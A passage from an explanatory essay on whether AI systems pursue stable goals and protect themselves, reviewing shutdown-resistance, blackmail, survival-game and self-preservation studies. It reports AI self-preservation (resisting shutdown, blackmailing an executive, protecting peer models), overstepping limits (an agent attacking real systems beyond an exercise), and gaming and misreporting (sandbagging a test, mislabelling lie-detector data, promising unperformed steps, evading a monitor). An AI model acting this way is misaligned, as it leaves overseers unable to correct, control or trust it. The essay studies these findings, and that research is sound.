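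The goal of completing the exercise therefore explains most of what Mythos 5 did, and some reluctance to harm real people explains why it gave up when the evidence was beyond doubt. Hostility to humans would explain very little. By Jaeger's standard, the model had no goal of its own because people had set the exercise, but it still harmed outsiders.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to continue. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most of the replays, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

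Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the intended limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The same model therefore behaved quite differently across runs of the same evaluation.

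### How stable are an AI's goals?

Anthropic also measured how long an instruction continued to affect the model's behavior. Shortly before harmful actions in the Mythos 5 incident, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. The model stopped at once in 90% of trials when the reminder was the last thing in its context window, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun. Some of the model's priorities are therefore less stable than an animal's needs, but this is not reassuring, because the instruction to respect limits lost its effect while the model kept pursuing the original task.

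An AI that pursued one goal with complete consistency would be more coherent than any person. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that greater intelligence leads to such coherence. He recruited 14 scientists who knew neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, roughly how well a single consistent set of goals explains what each one does. Within each category, the entries judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. Raters judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar estimated intelligence.

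Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and his raters disagreed widely about coherence. People may also mistake a plan they don't understand for no plan at all. He suggested that crows, for example, might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a later LessWrong post, objected that Sohl-Dickstein's instructions to raters mixed at least two notions of coherence. Another thought Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but pointed out that it is also more capable.

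The Google example exposes a gap in the reassurance, since a less coherent system can still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested a rough formula:

effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently

*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* recommends asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings, rather than how coherent it is. In an invented example, a system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently scores 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently scores 30. In a LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader identified the hidden premise that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also better at coherent planning. Humans are a counterexample if Sohl-Dickstein's raters were right that we are less coherent than simpler animals, since we have driven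 many of those animals to extinction.

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the correct answer is 10 and a model answers 12 and 16, its average is 14. Bias² is then 16 and the variance is 4, so error-incoherence is 4/20, or 0.2. If the model answers 7 and 13 instead, its average is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and error-incoherence is 1.

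Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. Harder tasks take longer, which explains part of this. But even on the same question, answers with longer reasoning were less consistent, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller ones' on easy questions, but about as scattered or more so on the hardest questions.

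In another experiment, networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right direction sooner than they learned to follow it consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

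*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's measure of incoherence ignores the size of the errors. A model that makes only tiny random errors can score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. It also argues that the study practically excludes, by assumption, models that scheme and deceive. Another difficulty is that scattered errors can come from a lack of skill, just as an archer whose arrows land all around the target is still aiming at it.

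Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to tasks with well-defined right answers, for which they don't think the training goals were meaningfully wrong. They worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, consistent errors towards that goal will dominate as models become more capable. They also found that combining several answers reduces variance, though an agent that acts in the world often can't undo an action and try again. Their models date from 2025. Agents have since managed much longer tasks, so they must have some way of keeping errors from accumulating.

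### Can many values keep one another in check?

Heylighen has a different reason to doubt that an AI would pursue one goal regardless of the consequences. He argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that animals don't maximise a single quantity but have many values, which often conflict and so prevent extremes. A very hungry person eats freely, then remembers wanting to lose weight once the hunger fades. An animal approaching something can flee when the sound of a cracking twig frightens it. Heylighen draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for whom achieving a goal meant keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits.

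Heylighen thinks language models have absorbed a similar mixture of values from human writing. He argues that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would not suggest using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He therefore denies that language models fit the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent could in principle have almost any goal. His reason is that language models learn their knowledge and their values from the same texts.

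He also argues that an AI with one overriding goal would face an impossible number of options. Chess alone allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves (30⁶⁰), assuming about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for hurricanes, rust, termites and much else.

That last argument would also imply that chess programs can't beat the best human players, but they do so without examining every sequence of moves, and an agent can likewise deal with obstacles as it meets them. The point about shared texts is also weaker than it looks, because when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, its values became much worse but it could still write and code.

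The idea that values check one another is more persuasive. Mythos 5 mostly stood down when it had unambiguous evidence that its target was real. But the incident also shows how such a check can fail, because concern for other people offers little protection if an agent can persuade itself that no people are involved. Early on, the model wrote that carrying out its plan on the real internet would not be acceptable. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, and continued.

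### Apes, sign language and AI scheming

People judge an AI's goals by interpreting its behaviour, and they can easily read too much into it. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, Cashmore (2026) suggests that we imagine AI rising against us because we attribute human emotions and drives to machines. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a more detailed case in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

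The most famous of these apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned more than a hundred signs. When she saw a swan, she signed "water" and then "bird". Admirers concluded that she had invented a name for it, but she might equally have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to find grammar in the signing of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. When he studied the video recordings, he saw that Nim often repeated signs a teacher had just made, and that Nim's longer sequences mostly added repetition.

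Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. It relies heavily on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what scheming is, and uses words such as "pretend" that assume a motive. In one well-known story, GPT-4 told a worker that it had a visual impairment to get the worker to solve a test meant to keep out robots. Told this way, the story omits how much the researchers had helped the model. In some later experiments, researchers told a model to achieve a goal at all costs, which makes it hard to know whether it acted on its own tendencies or simply obeyed. Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI can scheme, but want researchers to state hypotheses in advance and compare the behaviour with suitable controls.

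One reply is that safety tests don't always need to establish a motive. Developers need to know if an instruction that a real user might give leads a model to deceive people, even if the model was only obeying. This is a fair defence of experiments on what a model can do, but not of claims about what it usually wants. Unlike Terrace, AI researchers can also rerun a scenario with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with the reminders and the evidence that the internet was real. And the 2026 incidents happened in tests of hacking skill, where nobody was trying to provoke scheming.

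Reading too much into behaviour can also make a system look safer than it is. In July 2026, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation and appeared to believe it. In September, the company said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. Its researchers still sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. An automated monitor had the same weakness when Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 incident, flagging only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning but about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

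## Would an AI protect itself without an evolved survival instinct?

Mistakes like those of the Claude models in 2026 are easier to contain if people can switch the agent off. Whether an agent would let them is an old question in the AI debate, and both sides have appealed to evolution to answer it.

### Two arguments from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that an AI would not have a drive to protect itself. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but say it doesn't supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals the goals of survival and reproduction, as instincts deep in the nervous system. AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", they argue, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their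 intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun also point to Asian elephants, which are intelligent animals. The females live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. They think this suggests that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Yuval Noah Harari claimed at Davos that anything that wants to survive learns to lie, and that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, a 2026 Quanta Magazine essay by the science writer Amanda Gefter, disputes this.

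Both arguments use evolution to reason about self-preservation in AI. Zador and LeCun infer that without natural selection AI will have no drive to survive, while Harari infers from evolved creatures how an AI with that drive would behave. The elephant example supports a distinction between intelligence and dominance, but not between intelligence and self-preservation, since a peaceful female elephant also runs from danger. Harari's rule about how evolved creatures survive is also doubtful, because many animals survive by growing shells or running fast. The part of his argument that matters for risk is his claim that AI agents already want to survive, which depends on experiments with AI.

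By the three-step test, Zador and LeCun rule out an evolved survival instinct as a cause of self-protection in AI, but they don't rule out other causes. Their premise that intelligence can serve any goal suggests one, since a system usually has to keep running to achieve whatever goal people set.

### Four possible causes

An AI might protect itself for at least four reasons. The first is an instinct that selection produced, as in animals. No current model has a history that would give it such an instinct, leaving aside competition among AI systems.

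Self-preservation can also be an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else. Such an agent avoids shutdown because it has worked out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task.

A third possible source of self-protection is imitation. Language models learn from what people have written about their fear of death, and from stories in which computers refuse to be switched off. Evolution can therefore influence an AI indirectly, through its training data. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, considers this the most likely explanation of self-protective behaviour in current models.

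The fourth possible cause is a side effect of rewarding completed tasks. In an invented example, an agent in training meets an error message in 100 attempts at a task. In 50 of them it stops and earns nothing. In the other 50 it looks for a way round the error, and 20 of those attempts succeed, each earning a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.2 overall but 0.4 for the attempts that looked for a way round, so training makes the agent more likely to work round error messages. It may later try to work round a shutdown notice in the same way, without reasoning about its own future. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that researchers at Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI agents, have suggested a cause of this kind.

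These causes lead to different predictions:

| Cause | The task is finished, or someone else can finish it | The wording becomes less dramatic | Clear instructions put shutdown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved instinct | Resistance continues | Little change if the threat is the same | Resistance often continues |
| Instrumental goal | Resistance stops | Little change unless the agent expects different consequences | Depends on how much the agent cares about obeying |
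| Imitation of human text | Depends on what a person or character would do | Large change | Resistance usually stops, because the instructions call for an obedient character |
| Reward for completing tasks | Stops when the task is finished, but may continue if someone else could finish it | Little change | Resistance falls, but the habit may persist |

The predictions overlap, and two causes can operate in one model, so a single experiment rarely identifies the cause.

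### Staying on as a means to an end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the instrumental argument in 2008, drawing on economics. As Chin summarises it, almost any efficient goal-directed system would have reason to improve itself, keep its goal from changing, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The AI researcher Stuart Russell illustrated the last of these with the line "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Nick Bostrom's 2012 version, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that some intermediate aims would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations.

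A formula shows what the argument implies:

gain from resisting = P(task finished if the agent resists) − P(task finished if it obeys)

Suppose an agent has a 0.8 chance of finishing its task if it resists shutdown and no chance if it obeys. If finishing the task is worth 1 to the agent and resisting subtracts 0.1, perhaps because it uses up time, then resisting has an expected value of 0.7 and obeying has an expected value of 0, so the agent does better by resisting.

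If a copy of the agent would take over after the shutdown and finish the task with a probability of 0.75, the gain from resisting falls to 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05. This is less than the cost, so the agent obeys. It would resist only to get the task done. An animal's survival instinct protects the individual, so even a person with an identical twin jumps out of the way of a bus.

A replacement reduces the agent's reason to resist shutdown only if it would pursue the same goal. If developers shut the agent down because its goal was wrong, and the new version has a different one, the chance of achieving the old goal after shutdown is 0 again and the gain from avoiding shutdown returns to 0.8. The agent would then have the most reason to resist when people most needed to correct it. It might also protect a copy of itself that it expected to keep pursuing its goal.

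Mao proposes building AI that places no value on its own survival as such. In the formal definition, s and s′ are two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is running, U is how much the agent values a state, and G is how far the state achieves its goal:

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

The agent in the example already fits this definition, because it values running only for the sake of the task. It still resists shutdown when it has no copy. Removing an attachment to survival would therefore leave the instrumental motive in place, unless something in the goal made the agent willing to stop.

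Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies AI, told Gefter that people don't behave as the instrumental argument predicts. Someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't first accumulate resources and make sure nobody can stop them. That is true, but people also have many other aims, and hardly anyone tries to stop them fetching coffee, so elaborate precautions would take much more effort than they were worth.

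Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar but more precise objection, that staying on may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them together, because the agent may also care about respecting people's wishes. In the example, if disobeying people lowers the agent's utility by 0.9, it obeys even without a copy. The argument therefore needs a further premise about what else an AI cares about, and how much.

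### What the shutdown theorems assume

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with proofs. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that where shutdown is a final state, avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions, because shutdown cuts off every other outcome.

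In a hypothetical example, an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose one of nine other lasting outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one its reward function ranks highest, there is a 90% chance that the best policy is to stay on.

The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, which no language model does. It also counts reward functions regardless of whether training would produce them. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed the second problem in 2023 by considering only reward functions that fit an agent's training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for another state that the agent can keep returning to produces a second function. This function fits the training equally well, because neither state appeared in training, but it favours staying on if the agent gives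 enough weight to distant rewards. If there are ten such states, each function that favours shutdown has ten counterparts that favour staying on.

Thorstad objects that this proof treats all the functions that fit the training as equally likely. He gives the example of someone who has learned not to steal and comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. Adding more ways to misuse the snake hardly makes theft more likely, because the person applies what they have already learned. Language models also apply their training to new situations. This is a good reply to the claim that most possible goals favour resistance. But training might itself lead an agent to resist, for example if it has taught the agent to get past whatever interrupts its work.

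A third result, from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, gives a reason for an AI to accept an off switch. In an invented case, an agent believes that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of costing that person 20. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being harmful, and a person with an off switch would stop the plan exactly when it is harmful. If the agent leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Disabling the switch would lower the expected value because a harmful plan could then go ahead, so the agent should leave it alone. However, an agent that is certain its plan is worth 10, and thinks the person has a 10% chance of stopping it by mistake, expects 9 if it leaves the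 switch alone and 10 if it disables it. Uncertainty about what people want therefore makes an agent easier to stop, but only if the agent aims to give them what they want.

### Palisade's shutdown study and its reanalysis

Researchers first tested for self-preservation in AI models with questionnaires. In 2023 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, as *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts. A model's answers about shutdown may not reliably predict its behavior, so later researchers gave models tools and observed how they used them.

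Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a series of math problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

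The researchers had not told the models in those trials to allow shutdown. When they added that instruction, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over the current task, and 2% when it gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined a similar set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight to the step that would shut it down.

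| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told clearly that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown request arrives after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini's 93% figure comes from a strict measure that also counted harmless delays, such as handing in answers early, so it is not the rate at which Gemini sabotaged the shutdown. The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 trials each. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's own clarified wording, it worked less well than DeepMind's, so small differences in phrasing mattered. A perfect record over 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the researchers accept that resistance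 might reappear in a larger sample or a modified test.

The last two rows of the table are strong evidence against a survival instinct. A fear of death like an animal's would not disappear once the work was done, and the threat of deletion should have made it stronger. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it resisted shutdown because of the task. Whenever it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or save its progress. It often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

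In the comments on the post, one reader argued that these results fit instrumental convergence. The model predicted that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, the reader said, but for now it gave more weight to explicit instructions. The reader added that developers can forbid resistance to shutdown but can't list every harmful act that might help with some task. One of the researchers replied that a model might resist because shutdown would stop its current task, or because training has made it seek to preserve itself whenever it can. He thought the first, narrower kind of instrumental behaviour explained all the results.

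They mainly disagreed about how more capable models would behave. The reader expected such a model to notice that staying on helps with nearly every task, which would turn narrow resistance to shutdown into general resistance. The experiment can't show whether this will happen. But even narrow resistance could be a problem in an agent whose task lasts for months, since it would have a reason to avoid shutdown the whole time.

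Thorstad adds that none of the models in Palisade's study was doing anything harmful when it faced shutdown, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. He therefore sees the study as weak evidence that future AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe, when people would presumably give clear and urgent reasons for stopping it.

### Blackmail, role-play and human stories

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models under more dramatic pressure. According to Chin, the researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs, according to Mao,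 and models from the other companies also behaved harmfully. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Anthropic reported no such behaviour in real use.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the motive. They report that the threat of replacement alone led models to act harmfully, and that a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction alone led them to leak confidential documents. A wish to survive therefore can't explain all the results.

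*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also points out that the scenario made a harmful act the only way to preserve the goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given. Some justified their actions by their value to the organisation rather than by any interest of their own.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry prefers to explain the blackmail as imitation. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, a March 2026 essay that also appeared on Human Progress, he argues that language models are extremely good at continuing a story. Every detail of the story given to the model pointed towards blackmail, and sympathetic colleagues mourned the coming shutdown as though a friend were about to be executed. He thinks it would have been surprising if the model had not produced something like a desperate attempt to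 save its life.

One result counts against the simplest version of this account, in which the model was merely playing along with an obvious piece of fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. If it had only been playing along, recognising the fiction should not have made it behave so much better. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. A model can also reproduce what threatened people do without representing the scene as a story.

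Experiments that change the training text provide better evidence for imitation. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on short answers that presented continued operation as worth protecting, for example because shutdown would lose unfinished work. The models then argued against shutdown or replacement in new scenarios. Training text can also make self-protective behaviour less common. In the *Teaching Claude Why* experiments, training on documents and stories about good AI behaviour cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, according to Chin, and recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test.

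Gefter criticises how people retell such experiments. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server, and that it really did not want to be shut down. Gefter traced the story to a test by Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI. The researchers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Hinton told her that he had instead based his remarks on Anthropic's report on Claude 4. Her correction is important because the model may simply have obeyed, but such instructions don't explain all of this behaviour. According to Chin, when Apollo tested OpenAI's o1, the model tried to disable oversight in about 5% of runs with a strongly worded goal and in just under 1% without one.

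Gefter concludes that people have no reason to fear an AI that tricks or destroys them to avoid shutdown, unless they tell it to. That exception is broader than it sounds, because the models in Palisade's first condition were given only a list of mathematics problems to solve, with no instruction to achieve anything at all costs.

Boudry's broader argument has a similar gap. He points out that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, even though being switched off would stop it from winning. But a chess program can only choose chess moves and has no representation of the plug. An agent with access to the computer that runs it can learn about a planned shutdown and try to prevent it.

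He also recommends giving AI systems conditional goals, such as pursuing an aim only while running and always subject to further instructions. This is sensible, and DeepMind's results suggest that stating the condition clearly can work very well. But developers of language models don't write goals directly into the weights. They can reward a model for accepting shutdown in training, but then they have to test whether it also accepts shutdown in other situations. Boudry thinks role-play that is equivalent to deception is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts.

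### A simulated struggle for survival

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a situation closer to an animal's. Their agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and food restored 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions included these rules but no command to survive.

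In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. These rates are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials per condition. If so, 83.3% is five trials out of six, and small differences between models mean very little.

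Adding one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. But the sentence could equally have changed which kind of human behaviour the model imitated. The result fits both readings, because a person with a real survival instinct would also relax on learning that it was only a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with or without the sentence.

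In another test, agents had to fetch treasure from the north. Seven of the eight models always complied when the path was safe. When the route led through poison that the instructions described as deadly, compliance fell to 33.3% for four of them, including GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. Refusing to enter the poison looks like self-preservation at the expense of the task, but an agent may also refuse because it expects to die before it can deliver the treasure.

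Masumori and Ikegami attribute these behaviours to human text, which is full of reasoning about survival. Their "survival instinct" is therefore closer to imitation than to the instinct Zador and LeCun say AI lacks. Their instructions to the agents also encouraged such language by stating when the agents would die and whom they could kill, and by asking them to describe their thoughts and feelings.

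### Tests from 2026

Newer studies make it easier to separate a model's concern for itself from other influences. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked each model to make the same decision twice. In one version it was the software currently in use, and in the other it was the proposed replacement. The test scores of the two systems were the same in both versions, and the replacement was slightly better on average. A consistent adviser would give the same recommendation each time. The researchers measured how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, but switching when it was the new one:

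self-preservation rate = inconsistent pairs that favour the model's own role / all pairs

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models scored above 40%. Grok 4 Fast scored 77.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3.5%. A low score doesn't prove good judgement, because in a separate test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models that did worse on those benchmarks.

Models that reasoned for longer were usually less biased. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. If the bias came from a careful calculation that survival is useful, more reasoning should have strengthened it. The drop is consistent with a model that starts by playing its assigned role and corrects itself as it reasons further. But some models also identified the scenario as a test during longer reasoning, which may have improved their scores. Telling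 one version of Qwen3-30B that its successor was a fine-tuned version of itself lowered its rate from 33.2% to 16.7%, as the example with the copy predicts, although people also find it easier to hand over to a relative or a pupil than to a rival.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues found that models also protect one another. All eight models they tested sometimes misbehaved to keep another model from being shut down, for instance by introducing errors into their reports. They did so more often for models that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99%. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other model.

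A self-preservation instinct does not explain this behaviour, and neither does the assigned task, which the models undermined. According to another Fortune (2026) article, the researchers suggested that the models may be reproducing the human tendency to protect loved ones and strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming others. Both suggestions fit imitation better than the other three causes.

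*Instrumental Choices* (2026) found evidence for the instrumental account instead. It gave agents realistic tasks with a shortcut that broke the rules, which they rarely took. Making the shortcut more useful or necessary to the task increased rule-breaking more than raising the stakes or adding language about the agent's own existence. The study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

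The most detailed comparison, SurvAIval (Zhang et al., November 2026), gave 15 models a decision about themselves, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand over to a replacement or report their own mistakes. A simulated person left the decision to the agent, and the researchers checked both what the agent wrote and what it did with its tools. In 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse a change to itself. In 70% of these cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the person did not get the outcome they needed. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

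For 12 of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues changed one pressure at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% of episodes to 3%, while those in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases in which it cited the task fell by roughly half, while those in which it cited its own fate did not change. The second result resembles the example with the copy, since an agent that cares about the work has less reason to resist when the work can continue without it.

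Stated reasons can be misleading, so the researchers also built pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in who bore the cost:

| Decision | Rate in one version | Rate in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately failing a short knowledge test | 24% when a high score would lead to the agent's replacement and deletion | 5% when the score had no such consequence |
| Mislabelling data for a lie detector | 21% when it would monitor the agent | 7% when it would monitor another agent or an employee |
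| Resisting an order to uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of its notes | 10% when it did not |
| Resisting a cost cut | 51% when it would remove the agent | 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool |

The first two pairs show agents behaving worse when their own future was at stake. The third shows that concern for other people can look like self-preservation. The fourth shows that agents sometimes resist a cut that doesn't threaten them. Some cases are debatable. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues counted this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but many employers would welcome it.

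### Which causes the evidence favours

Resistance to shutdown during a task seems to come mainly from the task itself. It disappeared in DeepMind's experiment when the work was finished, and it fell in SurvAIval when the work could continue without the agent. The second finding slightly favours a narrow instrumental goal over a habit of finishing, because a habit should not depend on whether anyone else can do the job. But the two probably occur together, since Claude Mythos 5 often ignored a recent reminder of its limits once it was several steps into its 2026 exercise, which looks more like habit than calculation.

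Imitation is the better explanation when an agent protects itself or another model without benefit to its task. It explains why agents protect friendly models, why small changes in wording have large effects, and why stories about well-behaved AI reduce blackmail. It can also explain why agents in SurvAIval reacted more strongly to deletion than to restriction, since people do too. This conclusion is less secure because no experiment has yet removed human writing about survival from a leading model's pretraining data and measured the difference.

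There is much less evidence that models treat survival as a general instrumental goal, useful for almost anything they might want later. The argument for such a goal is still a reason to keep testing more capable agents, especially those with long tasks and lasting memory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that the two earlier studies it reviewed tested only reactions to an immediate threat. Those studies would not have detected an agent that quietly collected resources over several months in case someone later tried to stop it.

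None of the results needs an evolved instinct to explain it. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closest to behaving as though it had one, because its rate of blocking the desired outcome barely changed whichever pressure the researchers reduced. Training could have given it a stable tendency to resist, or it may be bad at carrying out such requests. Zador and LeCun are therefore probably right that AI self-preservation doesn't come from evolution, but wrong to infer that it won't occur. Harari is right that agents sometimes deceive people to avoid shutdown, but "will to survive" poorly describes a model that stops resisting when its work is done.

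Different causes call for different remedies. Giving an agent clear priorities and arranging for someone else to finish its work should help when it is protecting a task. When the agent seems to be protecting itself, Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting it instead of deleting it. Neither remedy is safe to rely on without checking what the agent does, because in 35% of the SurvAIval cases the agent promised to take the required step but never did.

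## Are AIs under natural selection, and would that make them selfish?

Zador and LeCun assume that AI systems have no history of natural selection. Dan Hendrycks disagrees, arguing that competition between companies and between militaries selects among AI systems much as natural selection does among animals, and that the systems selected will tend to be selfish. If he is right, AI systems could acquire something like an animal's drives without anyone having designed those drives.

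### Lewontin's conditions and Hendrycks's argument

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin described natural selection in terms that don't mention genes. It needs three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Differential fitness: some variants survive and reproduce more than others.
3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the features that make this difference.

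The peppered moths of industrial England met all three conditions for natural selection, because they varied in colour, birds ate more of the conspicuous ones, and young moths resembled their parents.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development also meets the conditions for natural selection. Developers make many different systems, and people use and copy some of them more than others. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions or at least reuse their designs and data. Hendrycks calls this last condition retention, because one system doesn't have to produce the next. Web browsers evolved this way. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for better rivals, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, is based on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

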